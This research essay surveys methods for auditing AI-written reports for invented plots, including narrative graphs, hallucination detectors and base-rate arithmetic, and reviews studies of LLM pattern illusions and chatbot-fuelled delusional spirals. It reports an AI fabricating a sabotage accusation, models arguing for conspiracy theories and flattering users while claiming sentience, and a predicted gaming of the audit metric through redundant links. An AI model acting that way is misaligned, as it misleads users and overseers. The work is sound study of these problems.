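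The contradiction is partly a matter of wording, because the software measures whether neighbouring paragraphs are about similar things, not whether their claims fit together. The outage report could move from Reyes's grudge to a locked database to Northgate's product launch and get a low score, although the plot explains all three. The evidence on AI outputs also shows the opposite pattern, with false outputs more coherent than true ones in the hallucination benchmarks that Sui and colleagues examined. So an auditor can't assume that either low or high cohesion is the warning sign.

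This looseness may be specific to websites. Miani, Adornetti and colleagues (2026), in *Leave the world(view) behind, but keep the words*, had 385 Italian students watch an ambiguous thriller and write about what it meant. Students who scored higher on conspiracy-belief questionnaires did not write less cohesive essays. A language model did not rate their essays as significantly more conspiratorial either, though the essays used more words typical of conspiracy texts. The researchers suggest that conspiracy websites pile up unrelated material to persuade readers, which the students had no reason to do, or that the cohesion measure works less well in Italian. Either way, the pattern found on websites did not appear in the essays, and an AI system's incident report is even less like either kind of text.

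### A graph classifier for Telegram messages

LOCO's networks describe whole groups of pages. *A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis* (Revilla, Fernández-de-Retana and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a graph for each message. The software picks out phrases that seem to name entities, learns which of them to connect, and uses the resulting graph to assign the message to one of two classes. The data are 5,000 English Telegram messages that challenge mainstream views on COVID-19, with 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing.

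They report a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.930 for the graph system, but its class scores are 0.895 and 0.945, which average 0.920. BERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned on the same messages without a graph, scored 0.897. If the class scores are right, the gain over BERT is 0.023 rather than 0.033. The best earlier system, a larger text model without a graph, scored 0.919, so the graph system roughly matches it with about a third as many parameters.

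One of their experiments gives weak evidence that the pattern of connections between entities is informative. When they connected every entity to every other instead of letting the software learn the connections, the macro F1 score fell to 0.329. But 655 of the 1,000 test messages belong to one class, so a program that always chose that class would score 0.396. The fully connected model did worse than that, so it probably failed to train at all.

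Revilla and colleagues could also delete an average of 75.2% of the entities in a graph without changing its classification. This resembles the removal test, but they checked whether the classifier's answer changed, not whether the graph broke apart. The result also doesn't show that a few actants carry the story, because each entity's numerical representation includes a summary of the whole message, and the remaining entities may still hold much of the information from the deleted ones. The researchers call this part of the system a proof of concept.

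For an auditor, the two classes matter more than the scores. The "conspiracy" class is for messages that suggest a plot, and the "critical" class is for messages that attack mainstream views without suggesting one. A message that made false claims about a vaccine's side effects but mentioned no plot would be classed as "critical". Revilla and colleagues warn that the labels are "not a ground truth about legitimate speech". A perfect classifier of this kind would put the false outage report and a true account of sabotage in the same class, since both allege a secret plot.

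### Ordinary posts with the same roles

Greimas's roles fit a true account of industrial sabotage as easily as a false one, and Reddit posts show the same overlap. In the SemEval-2026 Task 10 competition, teams analyse more than 4,100 posts. Annotators had marked the actor, action, effect, evidence and victim in each post and decided whether it was conspiratorial. One team's paper, *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (Marhoefer, Suvakovic and colleagues, 2026), points out that non-conspiratorial posts can also contain a complete set of actor, action and victim. In its example, a post cites a report that Germany upset other EU countries by securing a disproportionate share of the bloc's vaccines. The post has all five roles but no secret plot. Its graph would show a powerful actor harming victims, as a conspiracy theory's graph would.

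According to Marhoefer and colleagues, the two kinds of post differ mainly in framing and in the writer's attitude to the evidence. A conspiratorial post might say that "they" want everyone to believe something. The team's classifier used only the text, not the roles, and reached a weighted F1 of 0.77 on a test that left out the posts annotators had marked "can't tell" (18% of the collection). Their separate program for finding the roles reached a macro F1 of only 0.23, so adding its output might not have helped.

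*Conspiracy Frame* (Campana Piva, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Hills's work of almost the same name, tested whether extra structure helps models identify conspiratorial messages. The study breaks a conspiracy theory into a plan, its secrecy, an in-group, an out-group and a call to action. The researchers used this scheme to annotate 2,077 messages from popular Telegram channels listed as conspiratorial. They then linked the marked passages to FrameNet, a database of standard situations such as killing, and included this information in prompts to Llama 3.3 models. Overall scores stayed about the same. The models found more of the conspiratorial messages but raised more false alarms, and ordinary examples without the FrameNet information had a similar effect.

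Annotators also disagreed about which messages were conspiratorial. Their average agreement was 0.41 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and it fell to 0.23 for messages from new channels. This limits what a high score can mean, because a program can't reliably match labels that people don't agree on. Once annotators agreed that a message was conspiratorial, they agreed much more closely when marking its parts, with values from 0.63 to 0.81.

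Annotators labelled only 21% of the messages from these channels as conspiratorial. *Classifying Conspiratorial Narratives At Scale* (Diab, Nefriana and Lin, 2024) found something similar on 12 Reddit forums devoted to conspiracy theories, where a classifier marked about a third of the posts as promoting one. The rest included posts by sceptics and people debunking a theory. The estimate is rough, since the classifier ranked a conspiratorial post above a non-conspiratorial one in only about 79% of pairs. The paper's definition of a conspiratorial narrative also requires an agent, an action and a secret, malevolent aim, whether or not the story is true.

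These false alarms affect graphs as well as counts. If someone on a forum writes "Nobody hid anything in that restaurant", an extractor that misses the word "nobody" will add an edge for the accusation. A graph built from every post on a conspiracy forum may therefore include edges from posts arguing against the theory.

### A label for resistance to evidence

*CONSPIRED* (Bates, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 1,974 excerpts from conspiracy articles, annotated for six traits. One of these, "immune to evidence", is close to the idea of a self-insulating account. It applies when a writer treats evidence against a theory as part of the plot, as the AI system did with Cole's denial. But under the annotators' instructions, it also applies when a writer dismisses evidence by appealing to common sense, attacks its source or denies accepted knowledge. A writer could therefore get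 the label for rejecting a study without claiming that the study was part of the plot.

The two annotators agreed less on this trait (0.39) than on the traits overall (0.57), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the disagreement was about where a passage began and ended. In a later check on 31 excerpts with fixed boundaries, agreement on "immune to evidence" was 0.56, on a different measure. So people can recognise the trait to some extent, but not reliably.

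It is unclear how well language models recognise resistance to evidence. Bates and colleagues report only combined scores for all six traits, with a macro F1 of 0.44 for the best model and 0.62 for people. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, and today's would probably do better. However, every excerpt in the dataset has at least one of the traits, so even a perfect score would not show how often a model finds resistance to evidence in an ordinary report.

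Bates and colleagues deliberately judge the traits without regard to whether an account is true. They name Watergate and surveillance by the US National Security Agency as conspiracy theories that proved accurate, so the label doesn't mean an account is false.

### How rumours spread

Research on how news spreads has better labels, but it uses a different kind of graph, called a cascade. The first post of a story is the root, and each later post is joined to the one it came from. *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, studied about 126,000 cascades on Twitter. It labelled stories using the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations, so the labels refer to truth, at least for stories that fact-checkers chose to examine.

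False stories spread faster and reached more people than true ones, and their cascades were deeper, meaning longer chains of sharing. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. It seemed that the shape of a cascade could help reveal a falsehood.

A cascade's depth depends on its size. A cascade of three posts can have at most two steps, while one of a thousand posts can have many. Suppose that small cascades have an average depth of 1 and large ones 5, whether the story is true or false. If 10% of true stories and 40% of false ones produce large cascades, the average depth is 1.4 for true stories and 2.6 for false ones. The shapes then seem to differ, even though true and false cascades of the same size have the same average depth.

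Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander found something like this in the same Twitter data. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), they compared true and false cascades of equal size, and most of the structural differences vanished. False stories still spread to more people. Matching on size doesn't automatically erase every difference, because when Juul and Ugander applied it to cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions, differences between those kinds of content remained.

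Narrative graphs have the same weakness. More text gives an extractor more chances to find a link, and a story with more actants has more possible connections. A fair test would compare true and false accounts of similar length, subject and source type, with about the same number of nodes and edges. The comparison of Pizzagate with Bridgegate controlled for none of these. Miani and colleagues matched for topic and length, but they compared kinds of publisher rather than true and false stories.

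### Claims that change as they last

Change over time causes a similar problem. Tangherlini and colleagues expect the cast of an invented plot to settle early, but individual claims can keep changing. Cheng and colleagues grouped their 446,829 posts about COVID-19 conspiracies into claims and measured how long each one lasted, treating a claim as over when nobody had posted it for 30 days. Claims whose wording drifted noticeably on the first day lasted 27% longer than claims with no drift, after adjustment for how many people had posted and shared them.

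Claims whose stories changed also lasted longer. Those in which the type of actor changed lasted almost three times as long as others, and the results for actions and targets were similar. In one example, a post accused the national media of pretending that child trafficking didn't exist, and another version accused the Democratic Party of using it as a cover. In graph terms, a different actant fills the same role in the accusation.

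The direction of cause and effect is uncertain, because a claim that lasts a year has more chances to pick up a new actor than one that disappears in a week. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem for changes in wording by looking only at the first day, but they appear to have counted changes of actor over a claim's whole life. Changes of actor, action and target also predict little about how long a claim lasts. Statistical models based on them picked the longer-lived of two claims 55 to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

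The study includes no true claims for comparison, so it can't show whether false claims change more than true ones. Reporters covering a real scandal also replace one suspect with another as they learn more. An auditor who saw an AI system swap Reyes for a different engineer would need to know whether the system had found a new record or was trying to keep its story intact after a prediction failed.

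### Real plots across domains, false stories within one

Iran-Contra is another test of the rule. It was real, and it connected arms sales to Iran, hostages in Lebanon, Swiss bank accounts and a war in Nicaragua. For a while in 1986 it looked like two separate stories. In October, Nicaraguan troops shot down a plane carrying supplies to the Contras, and in early November a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales. Later that month, Justice Department officials found a memo in Oliver North's office about spending $12 million from the sales on the Contras.

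A graph drawn that week would have resembled Pizzagate's, with separate domains joined by a document, although the memo, unlike Reyes's email, meant what it appeared to mean. Deleting the memo would have removed the main evidence that the money went from one operation to the other. North worked on both, so the graph might have stayed connected through him, but only if the analyst had included that fact.

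MKUltra, a programme in which the CIA tested drugs on people, linked the agency to universities, hospitals and prisons. In 1973 the CIA's director ordered staff to destroy the files. Much of the detailed evidence comes from financial records that survived by accident, so a graph of this real plot would also depend heavily on one collection of documents.

False stories can stay inside a single domain. Between 1999 and 2015 the UK Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, for theft and false accounting, because faulty software called Horizon showed money missing. The branch managers, customers, auditors and accounts all belonged to the ordinary running of post offices. If an analyst deleted Horizon from a graph of this story, the graph would stay connected, because the managers would still run their branches and answer to the Post Office. Deleting everything that rested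 on Horizon's figures would remove the accusations of theft but still not split the graph, so an analyst who only counted the pieces would miss that the accusations had gone.

| | Mostly one domain | Several domains |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Bridgegate | Iran-Contra, MKUltra |
| **False** | The Post Office's accusations of theft | Pizzagate |

The false outage report could also have stayed in one domain. If the AI system had blamed a fault in the cloud region, the account would have been wrong without involving a sabotage plot, and all its actants would have belonged to infrastructure. Such mistakes are probably far more common in incident reports than imaginary saboteurs.

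These cases refute a strict rule, but Tangherlini and colleagues proposed only a tendency, which can hold despite a few exceptions. To measure it, researchers would have to collect many true and false accounts without considering their structure, then count how many fall into each cell of the table. Famous scandals are a poor sample because people know about them as a result of investigators connecting the pieces. A real plot that nobody has fully uncovered might look much more fragmented.

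### How often a flag would be right

Suppose this work produced an excellent graph test that catches 90% of false accounts (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of true ones (its specificity). A company runs it on 10,000 AI-written reports, 100 of which (1%) give a false account.

The test flags 90 of the 100 false reports. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 true ones, which is 990. Of the 1,080 flagged reports, only 90 are false:

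90 / (90 + 990) = 0.083

About 8% of the flags are right. The result depends heavily on how common false accounts are.

| Share of reports that are false | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 79% |

No study has shown that a graph can reach 90% on both measures when separating true accounts from false ones. The cohesion result from LOCO illustrates how far a real difference between groups can fall short of that. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width with averages 0.68 standard deviations apart, a cut-off halfway between the averages would flag about 63% of conspiracy pages and pass about 63% of mainstream ones. If the same error rates applied to true and false reports, and 1% of reports were false, fewer than 2% of the flagged reports would actually be false.

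A second test could help if its errors were independent of the first test's. With two such tests that each reach 90%, about 45% of the reports that both flagged would be false. Two measures taken from the same graph would not be independent, because a single extraction error could affect both.

Even the single test, whose flags are correct 8% of the time, could save time. If a person needs 20 minutes to check a report against the records, finding each false account would take about four hours among the flagged reports, compared with about 33 hours among reports picked at random. The company would still have to check 990 true reports that the test had flagged, and no one would check the 10 of the 100 false reports that it missed.

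## Checking reports and answers written by AI

An audit is worth running only if AI systems do invent connections like the one in the outage report. The closest evidence comes from psychology experiments on people that researchers have since adapted for language models. They use short invented scenarios and questionnaires, so they can reveal a tendency but not how often it causes errors in real reports.

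### Connecting ambiguous events

Illusory pattern perception is the tendency to see a meaningful relationship in evidence that is random, unrelated or too weak to support one. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested for it with three tasks in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. For each task, they collected 100 answers from each of nine models and recruited 100 people.

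The task closest to the outage report has two scenarios. In one, you are up for promotion. The day before you meet your superiors, emails between your boss and a coworker suddenly increase, and then you don't get the promotion. In the other, the families of three rival construction companies' owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, and later all three companies raise their prices. People and models rated how far the events might be connected, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal"), with 4 labelled "uncertain". People averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37. GPT-3.5 averaged 4.44 and GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24, so newer models were not closer to the midpoint.

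Mai and colleagues treat 4 as the answer that the evidence supports, so they count any higher average as an illusion. This is debatable, because rivals who were fixing prices might well meet and then all raise their prices. Someone who thought price-fixing was as likely as not before hearing about the visits should answer above 4 afterwards, while someone who thought it was very rare should stay below 4. The coworker could also be "connected" to the lost promotion just by having won it. Because the scenarios are invented, the ratings can't be checked against facts.

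The control versions are better evidence. In one, the promotion decision came before the emails, which counts against a connection, and in another, records prove the connection.

| Model | Evidence against a connection | Ambiguous | Direct evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

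All four models respond to evidence. But GPT-5.2 rated suggestive timing only 0.74 points below documented proof, which is hard to defend when the timing has several innocent explanations. Its average stayed about the same (6.17) when the researchers added eight more scenarios, such as a rival restaurant manager talking to a health inspector shortly before a bad inspection. Only models rated the control versions, so we don't know how large the gap would be for people.

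The other two tasks are less convincing. In one, participants read 26 statements about one group of animals (18 favourable) and 13 about another (9 favourable), then chose a teammate from one of the groups. People chose the smaller group 46% of the time and models 15%. Mai and colleagues take 50% as the neutral rate because the proportions are equal, but choosing the group with more evidence is a sensible way to break the tie. If every rate of good behaviour was equally likely beforehand, the expected rates are 19/28 (0.68) for the larger group and 10/15 (0.67) for the smaller. A model that always breaks ties the same way would choose one group 100 times out of 100 without inferring any false pattern.

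In a harder version, a slightly smaller share of the larger group's statements were favourable (16 of 24, against 9 of 13), and the four models tested still chose the larger group 65 to 78% of the time. This suggests that they give too much weight to the number of favourable statements, although the two shares differ by less than three percentage points. The third task asked the same kind of question about two companies' shares. The gap between people and models was smaller there, as people chose the less-reported company 40% of the time and models chose it 31% of the time.

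Treating closeness in time as a sign of cause made up 24 to 33% of the reasoning patterns researchers found when three of the models explained their ratings of the ambiguous events. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares such explanations to human confabulation because they can be plausible yet unconnected to the real causes.

### A reminder and internal steering

Mai and colleagues tried two ways of lowering the ratings in three small open models. The simpler one was to remind the models in the prompt to outline other explanations, weigh the evidence on both sides and acknowledge uncertainty.

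The other was internal steering. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find the ten features that changed most when they added the reminder. They then left the reminder out and pushed the model's activity in the same direction while it wrote.

| Model | Original rating | With the reminder | With internal steering |
|---|---|---|---|
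| Llama 3 8B | 5.94 | 4.90 | 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 4.14 | 3.44 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.12 | 3.80 | 4.04 |

Steering Llama with ten randomly chosen features lowered its rating to 5.31, more than two-fifths of the full effect, so the choice of features explains only part of that effect. Stronger steering lowered the rating to 4.06 but made 32 of 100 answers unusable.

The reminder would be easy to add to a request for an incident report, but it may only make a model more cautious in general. DeepSeek's model started close to neutral and ended below it. Mai and colleagues don't report what the reminder does when records prove a connection. A system that doubted a documented plot would also mislead the company's directors.

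### General suspicion and known theories

In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) gave four open models 126 statements from questionnaires that measure people's general tendency to believe in conspiracies. On a 1-to-5 scale, the models averaged 3.8 for statements that the truth is hidden from the public, 3.4 for statements that there are no coincidences, and 2.2 for statements about UFOs and aliens.

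Agreeing with these statements isn't always a mistake. It is probably true, for example, that many very important things happen that the public never hears about, and people in an earlier study agreed with that statement slightly more than the models did. The difference was clearer for the statement that seemingly unconnected events are often the result of secret activities. People averaged 2.88 and the models 3.8, although the 3.8 seems to be an average for a whole group of statements. Corso and colleagues also describe their method as asking a model to predict how an individual would respond, so the answers may partly be predictions of what people would say. When the researchers put conspiratorial beliefs in the prompt, average agreement rose above 4.5, which mostly shows that the models follow instructions.

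Models can also persuade people of a false plot when told to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. With its normal safeguards but permission to lie, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against.

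In another experiment, GPT-4o was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect on belief fell to 4.55 points when it argued for a theory and stayed about the same, at 11.0 points, when it argued against one. The share of its pro-conspiracy claims that an AI fact-checker rated false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The effect of arguing for a theory fell partly because of the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, which lowered belief by 14.4 points on average.

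Belief still rose overall, even though most of the claims were now accurate. Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion. A model can lead someone to a false conclusion by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Under the accuracy instruction, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 5 points. A statement-by-statement checker would find little wrong with these conversations.

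The last experiment used newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for a theory. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. Yet GPT-5.2 also gave the second-highest rating of the nine models to the ambiguous events in Mai and colleagues' study. A model that refuses to promote a known conspiracy theory may therefore still invent a new plot from a company's emails. Corso and colleagues speculate that this may be because training targets specific theories more than the general habit of suspicion, but the experiments used different models and questions.

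### An audit of one report

An auditor has to check the particular links in an answer and what supports them, because how much an answer reads like a story won't show whether it is false. In the only benchmark of ChatGPT answers that Sui and colleagues analysed, false answers scored 0.655 for story-likeness and true ones 0.638. That gap is about a tenth of a standard deviation, much smaller than the gap in a benchmark of human-written answers (0.620 against 0.518).

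An audit of the outage report could follow these steps:

1. Extract the graph and attach to each edge the sentence that states it. Mark any edge that the extractor inferred, because a single extraction error can change the result.
2. Record the source of each edge. Personnel records support "Reyes reports to Cole". The only source for "the email signals sabotage of the backup job" is the AI system's reading of the email.
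3. Find the edges that join domains. With only ten nodes, it is safer to take the domains from the company's organisation chart and list of systems than to let software estimate them.
4. Remove the sources one at a time, along with every edge that rests on them, and see how much of the account stays connected.
5. Check the links that hold the account together. Here, the auditor would read the emails before and after the suspicious one, ask Reyes what it meant, and see whether the backup logs suggest a duller explanation.

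The following table shows the result of step 4, keeping all ten nodes and deleting only edges.

| Source removed | Edges deleted | Pieces left | Nodes in the largest piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel records | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Infrastructure records | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Public information about Northgate | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Mail record showing that Reyes wrote the email | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| The system's reading of the email | 2 | 3 | 4 |

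The size of the largest piece identifies the weak point, but the number of pieces doesn't, because four of the five removals leave three. Removing the system's reading deletes only two edges but breaks up the account far more than removing any group of three. The auditor can start with those two claims instead of checking all twelve.

Step 2 is probably the hardest. If the AI system supplies its own citations, it may cite the email for a claim that the email doesn't support. The auditor has to open each source, at least for the edges that join domains, and decide whether the source states the claim or the system inferred it.

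Researchers have tested part of this procedure on AI text by extracting graphs from AI answers and comparing them with reference documents, which is close to recording sources. They have tried the search for links between domains and the removal test only on human writing, and the full sequence is still a proposal. A fair trial would also include a simpler method, in which a current language model reads the report and lists the claims the report most depends on. If the model finds the same two claims, the graph may not be worth the effort.

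### Comparing an answer with a reference

An auditor can also use graphs to compare an answer with a reference text they trust. In *Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection*, Landes, Herur and colleagues (2026) turn the reference and the answer into graphs of what their sentences mean. Their software, CalamrFlow, adds weighted edges between nodes that seem to match across the two graphs. A neural network trained on labelled examples then uses the combined graph to predict whether the reference supports the answer. The idea is that unsupported content will have few or weak matches.

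*KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) uses a language model to extract triples from the answer, then compares them with a reference, which can be a document or Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each triple in the answer, the software selects the most similar triple in the reference, and it gives labels with similar meanings the same name. The two sets of triples form two graphs. The software updates each node's label five times by combining it with the labels of its neighbours, then measures how many labels the graphs share. If this similarity falls below a threshold, the software flags the answer as a hallucination. It also identifies conflicting triples, which a language model uses to write an explanation.

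Both papers report high F1 scores, but some look much less impressive next to a program that flags every answer.

| Detector and benchmark | Share of items that are hallucinated | Detector's F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalamrFlow, HaluEval (general) | 52% | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| CalamrFlow, MedHallu (medical) | 49% | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| CalamrFlow, PubMedQA (biomedical) | 39% | 0.71 | 0.56 |
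| CalamrFlow, HDM-Bench | 76% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| KEA Explain, WikiBio (biographies) | 73% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

CalamrFlow clearly works on the first three benchmarks. But on HDM-Bench, it ranked a hallucinated answer above a supported one only 53.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. KEA Explain's balanced accuracy on WikiBio, the average of its accuracy on false and true sentences, was 0.523, which is also close to guessing. It did better on summaries of news articles, with balanced accuracies of 0.761 and 0.711. However, Haskins and Adams chose the thresholds that worked best on these same benchmarks, so KEA Explain would probably score somewhat lower on new texts.

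Landes and colleagues also trained a separate model for each benchmark. A classifier trained this way can learn how one benchmark's false answers tend to be written, which may not help it check a company's incident reports. On MedHallu, CalamrFlow beat GPT-4o by only 1.5 points, and a current model would probably do better than GPT-4o.

These scores don't show how much the graph's structure contributes. CalamrFlow's F1 fell as Landes and colleagues deleted a growing share of the edges in finished graphs. Moving edges to different nodes lowered it less, which suggests that their exact positions matter less than their number. In a second set of tests, with graphs rebuilt in a more controlled way, the score rose and fell irregularly as the changes increased. Haskins and Adams report no tests with parts of their system removed, so it isn't clear whether comparing whole neighbourhoods improves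 on matching triples one by one.

Even so, a reference can reveal errors that the removal test cannot. If the AI system had wrongly blamed a fault in the cloud region, its account would have a graph of the same shape as a true account's, but comparing the account with the logs could expose the error.

A reference helps less when the error is in the order of events. Zheng and colleagues gave existing statement-level checkers the full source text, and the checkers still did little better than guessing. Their own checker, DoveScore, also compares the order of events in the two texts and beat these methods by more than 8%. An auditor could check order in a narrative graph by adding dates to its edges.

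### When no reference has the answer

KEA Explain wrongly flagged many true sentences on WikiBio. Haskins and Adams suspect that Wikidata often lacked the people and details those sentences mentioned. A company would face the same problem, since no public database covers Reyes or the backup job. If it used its own records as the reference, they would support seven of the twelve relationships in the outage report. Public information about Northgate would support another three, but neither source shows what Reyes meant by the email.

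A good detector would therefore mark the two sabotage claims as unsupported, even if Reyes really had sabotaged the backups and left no other trace. The directors asked for a report because no existing document explained the outages, so any useful answer has to go beyond the records somewhere. The comparison can show where it does so, and the removal test can show how much of the account depends on that step, but neither can show whether the step is correct.

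The reference can also be wrong. A report accusing a British branch manager of theft would have closely matched the Post Office's figures even if the manager was innocent, because the faulty Horizon software had produced those figures.

### One report, many samples

Tangherlini and colleagues' method relies on thousands of tellings, and a single report is only one. An auditor could ask the system for 100 reports, but these would vary much less than 100 people's accounts. Based on the standard errors in Mai and colleagues' study, people's ratings on the ambiguous scenarios had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.95, compared with about 0.3 for GPT-5.2's.

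Repeated sampling is still useful for finding unstable claims. If only 12 of 100 reports mention a deal with the recruiter, the claim is probably a guess. If all 100 mention it, the system may have found good evidence or may have repeated the same mistake.

### Fiction, hypotheses and instructions

A graph doesn't show why a model wrote a claim. A thriller about Reyes could produce the same edges as the outage report, and so could a careful list of four possible causes that includes sabotage. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o followed instructions to argue for conspiracy theories in some conversations and against them in others. Graphs of those conversations would contradict each other because the instructions differed.

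The auditor therefore needs the request as well as the answer, and should label each edge as asserted, hypothetical, reported from someone else, or fictional. The removal test can then use only the asserted edges, which protects an honest report that considers sabotage and rejects it. But a report could phrase its whole accusation as questions and have almost no asserted edges to test, so it would be better to run the test both with and without the hypothetical edges, as with inferred ones.

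### Rewarding reports that pass

A model trained to raise any score can do so without improving at what the score was meant to measure. For example, *FactAlign* (2024) describes how a model can get a high score for factual precision by making very few statements. To discourage this, it also scores how much the answer covers, and gives full marks for coverage only if the answer reaches a set number of statements.

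The removal test has the opposite weakness. It favours accounts in which many links join the groups, whether or not the links are true. A model rewarded for passing could learn to add redundant links. This is a prediction based on how the test works, since none of these studies trained a model on it. A company could also encourage redundant links without any training if it kept using whichever system produced the most robust-looking graphs. An honest report that says its whole case depends on one email would score lower than a report that hid this dependence.

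Requiring a source for every link would help, as long as somebody checks the sources. Using the test to decide what to investigate would also be safer than rewarding systems for passing it.

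## Tracking false beliefs that grow in conversation

A single report shows what an AI system claims but not how the claims built up. A long conversation records each step, including who first made a claim, who repeated it and how the other side answered objections, so it is the best place to measure self-reinforcement, in which earlier statements of a claim make later ones more likely without new evidence. Researchers have begun to do this with chat logs from delusional spirals, in which a user becomes confident of something outlandish over a long exchange with a chatbot.

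### Four pathways of influence

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chatbot logs of 19 people. A language model labelled a message as endorsing a delusion if it seemed to express real belief in something impossible or highly implausible, and not to be part of a joke or a story. It gave this label to 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'.

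A statistical model then predicts whether the next message will get the label. Delusional messages from either speaker can influence later messages from either speaker, so there are four pathways: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each speaker to their own later messages. For a chatbot's message, the equation is

log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the chatbot's baseline, z₁ and z₂ are running totals of influence from the user's and the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and each β is the weight on one total. Every delusional message raises its sender's total, which then shrinks by a fixed proportion with each chatbot turn. The equation for users has the same form. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

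| Pathway | Initial strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Left after one turn | Left after three turns | Average across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| User to same user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.09 |

The user's influence on the chatbot is by far the strongest at first, but less than a quarter of it remains after one turn. The chatbot's influence on itself lasts longest and is the largest on average. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it.

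The effect builds up because new delusional messages arrive before the influence of earlier ones has faded. Under the average estimates, with one turn of decay before each reply, a chatbot initially has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion in each message. One earlier delusional message of its own raises the chance to about 16%, and a long unbroken run of them raises it to about 80%, even if the user has said nothing delusional.

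Chatbots and users don't differ much in how strongly a single message influences the same speaker's later ones. Much of the gap between the averages of 1.09 and 0.39 exists because the chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often, so the result is weaker evidence that chatbots are unusually stubborn than it first seems.

### Prediction and cause

To test whether the chatbots influenced the users, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the chatbot-to-user pathway. The fit became much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three parameters), so the chatbots' messages help to predict the users' messages better than the users' own history does alone. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it doesn't establish cause. If a user pasted a mystical text into the chat and both sides discussed it for an hour, each side's messages would help to predict the other's, even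 if neither had influenced the other. An experiment could distinguish influence from a shared topic, but inducing delusions in people would be unethical.

The labels are also uncertain. A majority of three human raters agreed with 75% of the language model's delusional labels for chatbot messages, and the model found 82% of the chatbot messages that the majority considered delusional. For user messages, the figures were 67% and 80%. A companion study's tables contain the same figures and show that each pair comes from only 20 messages. The language model also received the three preceding messages as context, so it could have repeated a misreading across consecutive messages, which would look like self-influence.

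The participants came through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them or through contacts in the media. Ten had mostly used GPT-4o, one had used GPT-5, and the model was unknown for the other eight. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users. Its estimates may describe the course of severe spirals, but they can't show how common spirals are or whether chatbots influence themselves less in harmless conversations.

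### Themes in the logs

The companion study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), describes the same 19 people's logs using 28 codes. Nine logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved the idea that the AI was sentient. Six included rituals, such as a special greeting to confirm the chatbot's identity, and three included a feeling of being watched. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

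On average across participants, the chatbots praised or encouraged the user in 65% of their messages, described the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance in 37.5%, and claimed or implied sentience in 21.2%. After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations tended to continue more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already deeply involved may have been more likely to turn to it.

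One log has a clear example of a self-insulating account. The user cited articles and other people's reports as evidence against AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed them. It then persuaded the user that discovering "something they have worked very hard to suppress" had put the user in danger. As with Cole's denial in the outage example, the story could be used to dismiss anyone who contradicted it.

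The catalogue has a code for explaining away counterevidence, and the language model applied it to 2.7% of chatbot messages. This figure is unreliable because, in a check of 20 messages, human raters agreed slightly less than chance would predict, and none of the messages received the code from a majority of them. The true rate in these logs may be much higher or lower.

### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

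It is tempting to blame spirals on careless thinking by users. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show that a user who follows the rules of probability can also be misled. Their explanation is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate what the user says. They simulate conversations about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

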